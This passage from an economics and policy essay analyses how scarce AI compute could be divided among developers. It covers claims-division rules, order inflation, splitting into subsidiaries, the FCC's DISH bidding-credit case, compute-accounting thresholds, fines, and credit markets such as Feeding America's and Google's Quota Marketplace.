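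Retailers limit how far they overstate their orders because, if output turns out to be high, a retailer that ordered double must take and store the surplus. Our five developers face no such risk because they know that only 400 units exist. They need 1,000 units between them, so at least one developer is always short and can gain by raising its claim. Without a ceiling, claims keep rising. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, reached a similar result for the proportional rule and for linear allocation, which deducts the same amount from every order. Under either rule, there may be no stable set of orders, and then a retailer can justify any order above its true need. Uniform allocation always has exactly one stable set, in which every retailer orders what it wants.

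People exaggerate less than this theory predicts, at least in a laboratory. Chen, Su and Zhao (2012), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, paid participants according to their results in a game with one supplier and two retailers. The supplier divided its capacity in proportion to orders whenever total orders exceeded it. Participants inflated their orders much less than perfectly rational players would have. A model in which players make mistakes and are unsure what their opponent will do fitted the data better. But participants moved closer to the rational strategy as they repeated the game. AI developers negotiate for compute repeatedly, with specialist staff and billions of dollars at stake, so they may exaggerate more than the participants did.

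*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* analysed real transactions for 3,251 products over 1,370 days in a supply chain with one supplier and 73 stores. When the supplier's stock ran low, stores rushed to build up their own stocks before it ran out. These runs increased the study's measures of the bullwhip effect, the extent to which shipments vary more than sales, by 6% to 19%. That is a modest increase, but the effect may be larger for training clusters, which are usually harder to replace than groceries.

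Exaggerated orders can also mislead suppliers about how much to build. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) describes retailers who ordered from several suppliers at once during a shortage. The suppliers mistook these orders for real demand and added capacity. Once supply caught up, the retailers no longer needed the extra orders, and the suppliers were left with large inventories and idle plants. In our example, if all five developers doubled their claims and chip makers expanded supply to 1,000 units, the other 1,000 units of apparent demand would disappear. Some exaggeration might still help buyers, since Lariviere and Cachon found that a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that retailers can manipulate.

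Public evidence on whether buyers of AI chips overstate their need is indirect. Some start-ups overbook compute as a hedge, and Chinese orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards far exceed what Nvidia can reportedly make. If a buyer expected Nvidia to fill half of each order, it could get the 100,000 cards it needed by ordering 200,000. But the buyers may need all the cards they ordered, and the order total alone doesn't show whether they do. Nvidia's reported glut of wafers and memory doesn't show this either, because it could have come from inflated orders or from late data centres.

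### Chips, memory and network together

Developers that share a cluster need processors, memory and network capacity in different proportions, so they can also misstate the mix of resources that each job requires. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended the equal-awards idea to several resources at once.

A user's dominant resource is the one it receives the largest share of. Ghodsi and colleagues' rule gives every user the same share of its own dominant resource, as far as supply and demand allow. In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. The first user's jobs each need 1 processor and 4 GB, so its dominant resource is memory. The second user's jobs each need 3 processors and 1 GB, so its dominant resource is processors. The scheduler keeps starting a job for whichever user has the smaller share of its dominant resource. The first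 user ends up with three jobs, which take 12 of the 18 GB, and the second with two jobs, which take 6 of the 9 processors, so each has two-thirds of its dominant resource.

The method treats network capacity as a third resource. If there were 9 units of it and each job needed one, the five jobs would use 5 and the division would stay the same.

If the first user instead says its jobs need 8 GB each, its recorded share of memory rises twice as fast with every job, so the scheduler prioritises the second user sooner. When the processors run out, the first user has enough for only 1.8 jobs instead of 3 (the model allows fractions of a job). Claiming to need 2 processors per job would also hurt the first user, leaving it with enough for 2.25 jobs. The method is strategy-proof because a user that inflates its requirements gets less useful work done by the time it reaches the common share.

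Other sensible-looking methods are easier to manipulate. Ghodsi and colleagues compare theirs with a market in which every user starts with an equal part of each resource and trades. In that market, the second user in the same cluster could raise its share of the processors from 55% to 60% by claiming 2 GB per job instead of 1. They also consider a scheduler that tries to keep the cluster as busy as possible. Two users have identical jobs that each need 1 processor and 2 GB, in a cluster with 100 processors and 100 GB. If one of them claims to need 2 processors per job, its jobs appear to use the cluster more fully, so the scheduler prefers them.

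Users of real clusters have gamed allocation rules in similar ways. At one cloud provider, users had separate quotas for the "map" and "reduce" stages of data-processing jobs. Some found the map quota low, so they ran map work in the slots meant for reduce work. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy for a certain share of the time, such as 80%. To reach that share, users ran loops that did no useful work.

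Dominant resource fairness also has limits. Jobs start and finish at different times, and how long a job takes depends on the resources it gets. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) argues that strategy-proofness has to be re-examined because a false requirement changes these times too. Sadok, Campista and Costa point out that the method guarantees fairness only while users' demands stay the same, and they propose a version that takes past use into account. Under the original method, a user that asked for little last month gets no credit for it this month.

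### Rules based on past use

Allocators are tempted to rely on developers' past use because an auditor can check it but can't check a private forecast of need.

A use-it-or-lose-it rule withdraws compute that a developer leaves idle. It works against hoarding but misses most exaggeration. When D claimed 160 units under the proportional rule, it received 59, still less than the 80 it needed. D would use all 59, so an inspector would find no idle compute.

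The rule can also lead developers to waste compute. Suppose C receives 60 units but has useful work for only 42, and must give up units until it is using at least 80% of those it has left. If C runs pointless jobs on another 6 units, it uses 48, which is 80% of 60, so it keeps the whole allotment and leaves 12 units idle. The other developers could have used all 18 of those units. Airlines face a similar rule for airport slots, and a similar temptation to waste slots in order to keep them. An allocator could reduce the waste by letting developers return units without losing their place in later rounds.

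Allocation by past use bases each award on the previous period's consumption. Lee and colleagues recommend it as a remedy for the rationing game and report that General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard have used it. A developer no longer gains by exaggerating its order, but it can still secure a larger award by increasing its use.

*Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) studies the version that car makers call "turn-and-earn", in which a dealer earns a future car by selling one now. Its model has one supplier and two dealers who serve separate markets over two periods. Demand is low in the first period and may be high in the second. The dealer that sells more in the first period gets priority in the second. When capacity is enough for low demand but not for high demand, both dealers sell more in the first period than is profitable. They increase their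 sales by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage. For a given price and capacity, dealers never earn more than under a fixed division, and the supplier never earns less.

Cachon and Lariviere also calculated results for 36 combinations of costs and demand, letting the supplier choose its price and capacity. The supplier gained from turn-and-earn in 19 of them, by more than 10% in ten cases and by more than 50% in four. In three cases the dealers lost more than the supplier gained.

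A developer may run jobs that have no value to anyone in order to protect its next award of compute. Suppose the allocator divides each month's 400 units in proportion to the previous month's use. D receives 32 units but has useful work for only 20 this month, while the others use all of theirs. If D uses only 20, its next award falls to about 21, but it can keep its 32 by running pointless jobs on the other 12. At 1,000 H100s per unit and about 1,000 watts per chip, those jobs would consume roughly 9 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a month. If all five developers had useful work for only 60% of their awards and filled the rest with pointless jobs, they would waste 160 units and their shares would not change.

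Past use is a particularly poor guide to the needs of new and fast-growing developers. Many car dealers complain that allocation favours established dealers, and some manufacturers make exceptions for new dealerships. An allocator of compute would need similar exceptions, since a newcomer has no past use.

### Making claims costly

To learn about future need, an allocator has to make exaggerated claims expensive for the developer. Fines could do this if the allocator could prove that a forecast was dishonest, but it usually can't. A commitment doesn't require that proof, because it costs the developer money whether it lied or guessed wrong.

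In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for everything the supplier delivers, used or not. This deters overstating best when supply might turn out to be ample. Suppose D doubles its claim to 160. In a shortage it gains 27 units, but if there is enough for everyone it pays for 80 units it can't use. If D's profit on a useful unit equals the price of an idle one, doubling its claim is profitable only when the chance of a shortage is above about 75%. Under a legal cap fixed at 400 units, the shortage is certain, and D could raise its claim to 230 before paying for any unit it didn't need.

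A deposit is charged on the amount claimed, so it can discourage exaggeration even when a shortage is certain. But if the supplier refunds the deposit on unfilled orders, a developer that exaggerates loses only the use of the money until the refund. Suppose a unit costs $2 million and the deposit is 30%. By doubling its claim, D ties up another $48 million. If it can borrow at 10% a year and gets the refund after six months, this costs $2.4 million. D gains 27 units, so it pays less than $90,000 extra for each, or about 4% of the price. Refundable deposits therefore do little to stop well-funded developers from exaggerating, although small, honest developers may struggle to pay them.

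A non-refundable fee on each unit claimed would be a stronger deterrent, but it is hard to set. Under the proportional rule, starting from honest claims, claiming one extra unit brings E about 0.39 units of compute, D 0.37 and A only 0.2. If a unit is worth the same to every developer, a fee high enough to stop D from exaggerating would lead A to claim less than it needs, so the allocator would have to charge different fees to developers of different sizes.

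Lee and colleagues describe a contract that makes forecasts binding in stages. The buyer submits its first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may change the forecast by up to 30%, and four weeks after that by up to 15%. The third figure is a firm order. If D needed 80 units but first forecast 160, it could not reduce its order below about 95, so it would have to pay for about 15 units it couldn't use. It could forecast up to 134 units and still reduce its order to 80. The contract therefore leaves D some room to exaggerate if the supplier reserves capacity based on first forecasts, but it also lets an honest developer correct a mistake. For training clusters booked a year or more ahead, an allocator might have to allow larger changes, which would leave more room for exaggeration.

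Lee and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers share information about their capacity, because buyers sometimes inflate orders to protect themselves against a shortage that doesn't exist. Sharing this information would not help when the shortage is real.

Take-or-pay works better with equal awards than with the proportional rule. Under equal awards, A, B and C gain nothing by exaggerating. D could get up to 95 units by doing so, but it would have to pay for the 15 it couldn't use. Unless D could rent those units out for more than it paid, it would do best to claim 80.

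## When does a developer gain by misstating its size?

Under equal awards, a developer gains little by exaggerating its need but can gain much more by applying more than once. Suppose A sets up five subsidiaries, each of which claims 100 units. The allocator now has nine applicants instead of five. E receives its 20 units, and the other eight share the remaining 380, so each gets 47.5. A's subsidiaries receive 237.5 units in total, compared with the 100 A would have received as a single applicant. B and C each drop from 100 units to 47.5, as does D from 80.

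A developer can gain by splitting into several applicants when every applicant gets an equal share. It can gain by appearing smaller than it is when small developers get a set-aside, discount or exemption, and by appearing larger when shares are based on past use or holdings.

### Splitting and merging

The table shows what A receives if it applies as five firms, and what C, D and E receive in total if they apply as one developer claiming 250 units.

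| Rule | A as one applicant | A as five applicants | C, D and E separately | C, D and E as one applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal awards | 100 | 237.5 | 200 | 133 |
| Equal losses | 325 | 137.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Talmud | 150 | 250 | 125 | 125 |

Developers gain by merging under equal losses because the rule deducts the same amount from every applicant. C, D and E each lose their whole claim if they apply separately. If they merge, they become one of three applicants that each lose 200 units, so they keep 50. Those units come from A and B, which each receive 25 fewer than they would have without the merger. The merger could be genuine, and an allocator that wanted more competitors would have given three of them a reason to combine.

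The Talmud rule can reward either splitting or merging. With 400 units, it gives developers equal shares, capped at half of each claim, so A gains by splitting. With 800 units, it would divide the losses equally, so C, D and E could raise their total from 150 units to about 183 by merging.

Under equal awards, A could split into far more than five firms. With 25 firms claiming 20 units each, it would receive about 345 units. If every developer split its claim among applicants claiming 10 units each, there would be 100 applicants, and each would receive 4 units. A would then have 200 units, B 100, C 60, D 32 and E 8. These are the same awards as under the proportional rule, which exaggeration can turn into equal awards.

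A can also gain without creating new companies. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, show that claimants can manipulate equal awards by moving claims among themselves. If A transfers 80 units of its claim to E, A claims 420 and E claims 100, and each of the five developers receives 80 units. Together, A and E get 160 units instead of 120. E can keep the 20 it needs and pass 60 to A, presumably for a fee. An allocator that bans multiple subsidiaries therefore also has to watch for deals between separate developers.

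In his 1982 paper on claims problems, O'Neill proved that under certain conditions only the proportional rule is immune to merging and splitting. Later economists showed that fewer conditions are enough. Ju and colleagues assume that there are at least three potential claimants, that the awards add up to the supply, and that no award is negative. They prove that if no pair of claimants can gain by merging and no claimant can gain by splitting in two, the rule must be proportional.

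Suppose a claim of 20 units receives 8. A claim of 40 must then receive 16, because its holder would split it into two claims of 20 if it received less, and two holders of 20 would merge if it received more. The same reasoning applies to claims of 60, 80 and so on, so every unit claimed must receive the same amount.

Moulin introduced a related condition for a fixed list of claimants: no group can gain by shifting claims among its members. The proportional rule meets this condition, but so does giving every claimant the same amount regardless of its claim. Equal division would give E 80 units when it wants 20, and it would work only if the allocator could keep new subsidiaries off the list.

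These results count against equal awards, which Sprumont's theorem supports. Equal awards resist inflated claims but reward developers for splitting, while the rule that resists splitting rewards inflated claims. An allocator therefore has to choose whether to check developers' needs or their identities. Identities seem easier to check, because ownership and contracts leave records. This favours equal awards combined with ownership checks, provided the checks work.

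### Looking large

Besides running pointless jobs to protect a share based on past use, a developer can change what it counts. Suppose the allocator divides 400 units in proportion to last month's use, which matched the five original claims. B used 250 units, 100 of them on chips rented from A. If both developers report those 100 units, A because it owns the chips and B because it used them, A's record rises from 500 units to 600. A's award then rises from 200 units to 218, and the other four developers lose 18 between them.

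The allocator can avoid this by assigning each chip-hour to one developer, either the owner or the user. The choice matters most to developers that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and to companies that rent them out, such as Google.

An allocator can also use one record for every purpose, so that the incentive to overstate size works against the incentive to understate it. If D reported 120 units of past use instead of 80, its proportional award would rise from 32 units to 46. But if the same record decided who qualified for small developers' benefits, and the limit was 100 units, D would lose those benefits.

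### Looking small

Suppose the allocator reserves 80 of the 400 units for applicants that claim 100 units or less, and divides both parts proportionally. Only D and E qualify, so they receive 64 and 16 units, twice what they would get under the ordinary proportional rule. A, B and C receive about 178, 89 and 53 of the other 320 units.

A then moves 100 units of its claim to an affiliate, which applies to the set-aside. The small applicants now claim 200 units in total and the large ones 800, so every applicant receives 40% of its claim. D falls back to 32 units and E to 8, the same amounts they would receive without the set-aside. A gains 22 units, B gains 11 and C gains 7. B and C might have had the lawyers to challenge the affiliate, but they are better off if they don't.

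### Northstar, SNR and DISH

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use parts of the US radio spectrum. In 1993, Congress told it to spread the licences among a wide variety of applicants, including small businesses, while avoiding unjust enrichment. The FCC offers small companies bidding credits, which are discounts on their winning bids. In the AWS-3 auction of 2014–15, a company with average annual revenue of no more than $15 million could get 25% off.

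*Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Millett, 2022), an appeals court opinion, describes how two new companies with virtually no revenue became some of the biggest winners in an auction of spectrum licences. Northstar and SNR won 43.5% of the licences with bids of $13.3 billion. They claimed about $3.3 billion in credits, $1.9 billion for Northstar and $1.4 billion for SNR, according to Next TV's *Court Won't Reverse FCC Call That Dish Controlled AWS-3 Bidders*. DISH Network, whose average revenue exceeded $13 billion a year, owned 85% of each company and financed about 98% of their winning bids.

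Under the FCC's rules, a bidder's revenue includes that of any company that controls it. DISH's 85% stake did not by itself establish control. Small bidders often depend on large investors, and the FCC lets those investors veto some major decisions to protect their money. It judges actual control case by case, using six factors that include who runs daily operations and who makes the main policy decisions. It also asks whether the contracts leave the small company any realistic choice but to sell itself to the investor.

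In August 2015, the FCC found that DISH controlled Northstar and SNR on all six factors. DISH had agreed to build and run their networks, and neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without its permission. The two had bid in tandem instead of competing. Each also had a single 30-day window in which to sell itself to DISH at a guaranteed return. A company that declined would owe billions of dollars and have far too little revenue to repay it. The FCC refused them the credits, and they then bought some of their licences and defaulted on the rest.

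The appeals court agreed in 2017 that DISH had control, but ruled that the FCC had not warned the companies that they would get no chance to fix their contracts. The companies then renegotiated with DISH, which gave up its management agreements and several vetoes. In 2020, the FCC found that DISH was still in control because it could block any significant borrowing and had gained the power to stop the companies from leasing out their licences. The court upheld this second decision in June 2022.

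The defaulted licences returned to auction in June 2026. DISH had paid $3.4 billion for these 200 licences and had already paid the FCC $500 million after handing them back. Neenan's *AWS-3 Re-Auction Clears $2.9 Billion* (2026) reported that DISH's parent company, EchoStar, would have to cover the shortfall if the new bids came to less than $2.9 billion. Bidding ended at $3.57 billion, according to SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026), so EchoStar had no shortfall to cover.

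The FCC prevented a company with billions in revenue from receiving a discount meant for very small ones. But it checked eligibility only after the auction, when the two DISH-backed companies had already outbid others. A critic quoted in RCR Wireless News' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms* said they had used the discounts to beat genuine providers in states such as Nebraska, Kansas and Vermont. DISH's chairman replied that his company had addressed all the concerns about control and that the FCC had declined several requests for meetings.

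Northstar and SNR disclosed DISH's stakes and called them non-controlling, so much of the dispute was about what counts as control. An allocator of compute could meet the same problem with a start-up whose main investor also supplies its chips. The allocator would have less time to resolve it, because a developer cannot return compute it has already used for training, whereas the FCC could sell the spectrum again eleven years later.

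### Size thresholds for AI developers

AI laws mostly use size thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. If the same thresholds also decided who needed a permit or qualified for a set-aside, developers would have a stronger reason to stay below them.

Some thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, measure the compute used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an amendment added the condition that the compute cost at least $100 million. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP, but it reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

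Anthropic has proposed a similar combination for federal law. The framework behind its draft bill applies to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The research test would cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything. But if a developer with $800 million of AI revenue and $1.6 billion of research spending could count as two equal companies, each would fall below both limits.

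Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should focus on companies instead of individual models, using a trigger such as a company's total annual spending on compute or AI research. Their main objection to model thresholds is that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They also warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just under a threshold, because training compute can be defined in many ways.

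A company-wide measure needs fewer of these definitions, because it doesn't matter which model a dollar or a chip-hour went into. But it matters more which entities count as part of the company, a question the FCC disputed with Northstar and SNR for seven years. A revenue measure also has to separate AI revenue from other revenue. A software company that adds an AI assistant to an existing subscription, for example, has to decide how much of the price counts as AI revenue.

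In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested after vetoing SB 1047, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. They recommend that governments be able to replace the metric a threshold uses as well as update its numerical value.

### What compute accounts must settle

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material made by other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that training after the first stage takes 10% to 20% of the total compute, and many observers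 expect that share to rise, which would widen the difference between the two measures.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose treating several legal entities as one developer if they formally collaborate on a model. A laboratory and its cloud partner that built a model together could not then each report half of the compute to stay below a threshold. An ordinary rental is different because the cloud company does not help design the model. Under a shared cap, the simplest treatment of a rental would be to require permits from the laboratory that uses the chips and check its reports against the cloud company's records.

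Deciding what compute to count is harder when a developer uses distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Casper and colleagues would include the teacher's compute in the student's total. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of developing the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had learned.

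How to count the compute used to train a teacher model depends on what the count is for. Suppose a developer uses 100 units to train a teacher and 10 units to train each of five students. It has used 150 units, which should all count towards a cap on total compute. But if a threshold for individual models uses compute as a proxy for capability, each student should count as 110 units, since it benefited from the teacher. A regulator should not add up these per-model figures to enforce the cap, because the total of 550 units would count the teacher's compute five times.

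Successive training runs are also difficult to count. Suppose the threshold is 100 units, and a developer trains a model with 60 units and later adds another 60. The latest run is below the threshold, but the model's total of 120 units is above it. Training runs also fail and restart from an earlier saved version, and developers try several versions before choosing one to release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out repeated computations and discarded versions. Casper and colleagues would count both, because the experiments helped produce the final model and exemptions would encourage developers to move work into the exempt categories.

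A cap on all of a developer's training compute avoids much of this argument, because a failed run uses permits just as a successful one does. It still requires distinguishing training from serving users, which may become harder if models learn continuously after release, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. Capping all compute would remove the need for this distinction, but it would make a company with many users look like one that trains very large models.

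Casper and colleagues suggest two exemptions. The first is for the compute behind free, openly available models made by others, partly because nobody may know how much their makers used. A developer would still have to count its own recent open releases, such as those from the six months before it began the new model. The second is for work that only reduces risks to society, if the developer can justify this to an auditor. This exemption protects safety testing, but under a binding cap it would also let developers use more compute, so they would have a strong reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

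### Checking ownership and use

The most direct remedy for splitting is to treat all companies under common control as one applicant. If the allocator recognises that A owns all five subsidiaries, A's award returns to 100 units. US export rules already consider a customer's ultimate parent for some purposes. But the DISH case suggests that the allocator should look beyond ownership percentages to financing, vetoes and rights to buy the company. For compute, it could also ask who decides which jobs run on the chips and who may use the finished model.

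A test so strict that it treated every large investor or cloud partner as the owner would hurt genuine small developers, many of whom need such a partner. It would leave the set-aside to start-ups with no serious backing. The allocator could help by publishing the acceptable contract terms in advance and letting applicants request a ruling before they apply. If a dispute was still open when the chips became available, the allocator could give A the 100 units nobody contested and lend the other 137.5 to the remaining developers until it decided.

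Measured compute use, taken from sources such as cloud bills and data-centre records, is harder to misstate than a developer's own description of its size. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that could support verifiable reports of how much compute a developer used without revealing its trade secrets. They say that such chips need more research on tamper resistance, privacy and cost. Measuring compute use also doesn't show who controls the company using the chips, so the allocator still needs a control test.

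Auditors would connect the measurements to the companies. Casper and colleagues want each developer to produce an itemised report explaining every estimate and exemption, much as companies document estimates in their financial accounts. They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that an error or false figure in one is less likely to keep a developer out of scope. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute was used, but it will have an invoice. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. Those evaluators would examine safety, but checking ownership and compute would need different expertise.

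Rules can also reduce the reward for looking small. Suppose developers that use up to 100 units pay nothing, while larger ones pay $1 million for every unit they use. A developer that goes from 100 units to 101 owes $101 million, so it will probably stop at 100. If the fee applies only to units above 100, the extra unit costs $1 million instead of $101 million.

A developer can still gain by splitting into smaller firms under this sliding scale. A developer using 500 units would owe $400 million, but five firms using 100 each would owe nothing. Only charging the same amount for every unit, starting with the first, removes that incentive, for the same reason that only the proportional rule resists splitting. Any concession to small developers therefore needs some check on who owns them.

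### How large a fine must be

Suppose a developer gains G by misstating its size, and the allocator catches one cheat in four. A developer that gets caught loses the gain and pays a fine, F, so the expected profit from cheating is ¾G − ¼F. Cheating stops being profitable when F is at least three times G. If the allocator caught half of all cheats, a fine equal to the gain would be enough, but if it caught one in ten, the fine would have to be nine times the gain.

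A gains 137.5 units by splitting into five firms. At $2 million a unit, that gain is worth $275 million, so the fine would have to be at least $825 million on top of the lost gain. If A had already used the compute and did not have to pay for its value, the fine would have to be four times the gain, or $1.1 billion.

The payment in the DISH case was much smaller relative to the possible gain. Northstar and SNR sought $3.3 billion in credits, and the $500 million payment was about 15% of that. With those amounts, ignoring legal costs and delay, a false claim would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection was above about 87%. The FCC's penalty applied to any bidder that defaulted, whatever the reason, so it was not designed to deter false claims about size.

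Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection. The US False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that obtain government money fraudulently and keep part of what the government recovers. Two telecoms lawyers are using it to sue Array Digital Infrastructure, formerly UScellular, over $113 million in bidding credits from 2014. They allege that Array used sham subsidiaries, which Array denies. Neenan (2026) reports in *Array Whistleblower Case not Wrapping Up Any Time Soon* that the exchange of evidence will last until March 2028, so rewarding informants does not guarantee a quick answer.

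A large fine has little effect on a subsidiary with no assets, so the parent has to be liable. An independent small developer may also be unable to pay, in which case the allocator could reduce its awards in later rounds. Fines of several times the gain should apply only to statements that a developer knew were false. If a developer honestly disagreed about how to apply a vague control test, returning the extra compute or paying full price for it is enough. The threat of a ruinous fine could discourage the small developers that the set-aside is meant to attract.

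## Can prices or internal credits divide compute better than a formula?

Fees and deposits can make exaggeration costly, but an allocator that sets them has to guess what a unit is worth to each developer. In an auction, the developers' bids set the price. Suppose the allocator offers all 400 units at a single price and raises it until developers ask for no more than 400. At $3 million a unit, A might want 190 units, B 100, C 60, D 30 and E 20, which adds up to 400. D could use another 50 units but values them at less than $3 million each, so it doesn't ask for them. Each developer drops its least valuable jobs without the allocator having to find out what they are.

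### Value and wealth

A price sends compute to its best uses only if the developers with those uses can pay the most. Suppose D could earn $5 million from each of 30 units but can raise only $60 million. At $3 million a unit, it can buy 20. The other 10 go to a richer developer such as A, which may value them at barely more than $3 million. D could borrow if a lender believed in its plans, but start-ups already struggle to finance their deposits.

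Bids also reflect only what a developer expects to earn. A university that gives its results away might produce more public benefit per unit of compute than any company and still have almost nothing to bid with. Both problems would affect the permit auctions that Christoph mentions.

One remedy is a special currency that can be spent only on the scarce good. The allocator gives each applicant as much of this currency as it thinks right, and the applicant decides how to spend it.

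### How food banks bid for food

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States, has used such a currency since 2005. Prendergast, who helped design the system, describes it in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016). Before 2005, the charity offered food in proportion to each food bank's need, which it estimated from local poverty and population. It didn't know what the food banks already had in stock, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which had a warehouse full of them. If a food bank refused a load, the charity still counted it as accepted.

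Feeding America gives each food bank "shares" in proportion to its measured need. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder spends the shares it bid. At midnight the charity redistributes the shares spent that day, using the same measure of need. Nobody can exchange shares for money. The system's designers rejected real money because food banks in the poorest areas might be the least able to raise it.

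Several auction rules protect small food banks. Bids are sealed, so a large food bank gains nothing by having an employee watch the auction until the last second. Small food banks can borrow shares without interest, and several can bid together for a truckload that none of them could use alone. In 2009–2011, about 12% of winning bids involved borrowed shares, mostly for expensive food.

The bids revealed large differences in value that the old formula did not account for. Prendergast estimates that food banks gave up 116 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of pasta. Before the change, a food bank with 10% more measured need received 10% more food by weight. Afterwards it received only 4.3% more, because larger food banks bought better food or left some shares unspent. This kept the prices of basic foods low for smaller food banks.

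In the published version of the study, Prendergast (2022) reports that small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, at little nutritional cost. He estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, although a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that the auctions caused. The system is still running, and KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) describes a food bank in Missouri winning a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

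This would be harder to copy for compute because Feeding America measures need from population and poverty, which a food bank can't inflate, and there is no comparable public measure of a developer's need. The gains might also be smaller. In his 2016 paper, Prendergast attributed more than 80% of the estimated gain from reallocation to lasting differences in whether food banks preferred quality or quantity. If developers all wanted the newest chips in the same month, they would have less to gain from trading. But developers differ in when their work is urgent and in which chips they can use, as do teams inside a single company.

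### Static quotas and Karma

Google has traditionally divided its AI chips into separate pools for its business units, as Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quota Marketplace*. Managers reviewed each unit's quota every three or six months, but needs changed much faster. A team between experiments left chips idle, while a team with a sudden deadline had to persuade managers to take chips from another team.

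Applying the equal-awards rule every few minutes would put idle chips to use, but it would ignore what each team had received before. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three users with the same average demand share six units over five periods. The rule gives one user 10 units in total and another only 5, because the second user needs most of its units when the others are busy too.

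The Karma mechanism uses credits to track what users lend and borrow. A user earns a credit when someone borrows a unit it has given up, and spends one for each unit it borrows. Each period, users also receive credits for the part of their fair share that goes into a common pool. In a shortage, the user with the most credits borrows first. In the example, all three users end up with 8 units. In tests based on real workloads, Karma reduced the differences in performance between users by a factor of up to 2.4 without lowering average performance.

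Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that users can't gain by overstating their need. A user could raise its total by up to half by understating its need, but only if it knew everyone's future demand, and it could lose far more if it guessed wrong. These proofs apply when the whole supply goes into the common pool. *Credit Fairness* (2026) notes that no one has formally analysed versions that guarantee each user part of its share. The proofs also assume that users don't lie just to hurt others, but competitors might.

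Karma fails when some needs are worth more than others, because a unit always costs one credit. Sivan and colleagues illustrate this with two teams that share two chips for two days. Both teams have enough work to use both chips every day, but the first team's work is urgent on day one and the second's on day two. Suppose a chip is worth 1 to a team on its urgent day and 0.1 on the other. The teams' requests look identical, so each team gets one chip a day, worth 1.1 to it over the two days. If each team had both chips on its urgent day instead, it would get 2. Teams can try to save credits by requesting nothing on their less urgent days, but then chips may sit idle when a team has a minor use for them.

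### Google's Quota Marketplace

Google now uses an internal market, the Quota Marketplace, to allocate several hundred thousand chips for training, a double-digit percentage of its AI chips. Thousands of employees use the market every day.

Company-level administrators set each business unit's purchasing power by giving it a market weight that reflects its importance. The unit's own administrators then give its teams a regular income of credits. A unit can't increase its purchasing power by issuing more credits, because its weight fixes their total value. If a unit with a weight of 100 issues 50 credits an hour, each is worth 2 in the common market, and if it issues 100, each is worth 1. Business units pay for their weights with dollars from their budgets that they could otherwise spend on staff or equipment.

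A team lists its jobs in order of priority and can set the highest price it will pay for each. Software turns this list, along with the team's income and savings, into a bid for each type of chip. About once a minute, the system finds the lowest price at which total demand doesn't exceed supply. Each team then receives:

chips = the smaller of (chips wanted) and (bid ÷ price)

Some business units also own chips from earlier purchases, which lowers the price their teams pay and so acts as a form of grandfathering inside the market. If a unit owns 60 chips and buys 40 more at one credit each, its teams pay an average of 0.4 credits per chip.

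In a single round, the market can produce the same awards as the rules in the earlier sections. Suppose our five developers are teams in one company, and each can bid up to 100 credits for a share of the 400 units. The price is one credit per unit, so A, B and C receive 100 units each, D receives 80 and E receives 20, as under equal awards. If they bid in proportion to their claims, they receive the proportional awards. Whoever grants the credits therefore still has to decide how much each team deserves.

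The market does better than a fixed formula when teams move credits between rounds. Suppose each team earns 100 credits a week, and D has routine work for 80 units this week and urgent work for 160 next week. If the company applied equal awards each week, D would receive 80 units and then 95. In the market, D can bid nothing this week and 200 credits next week. If the others each bid 100 credits a week, D receives 152 units next week. It gives up 80 units of routine work for 57 extra units of urgent work, which is worthwhile if an urgent unit is worth more than about 1.4 routine ones. A, B and C also gain about 8 units each over the two weeks, and E still gets all it wants.

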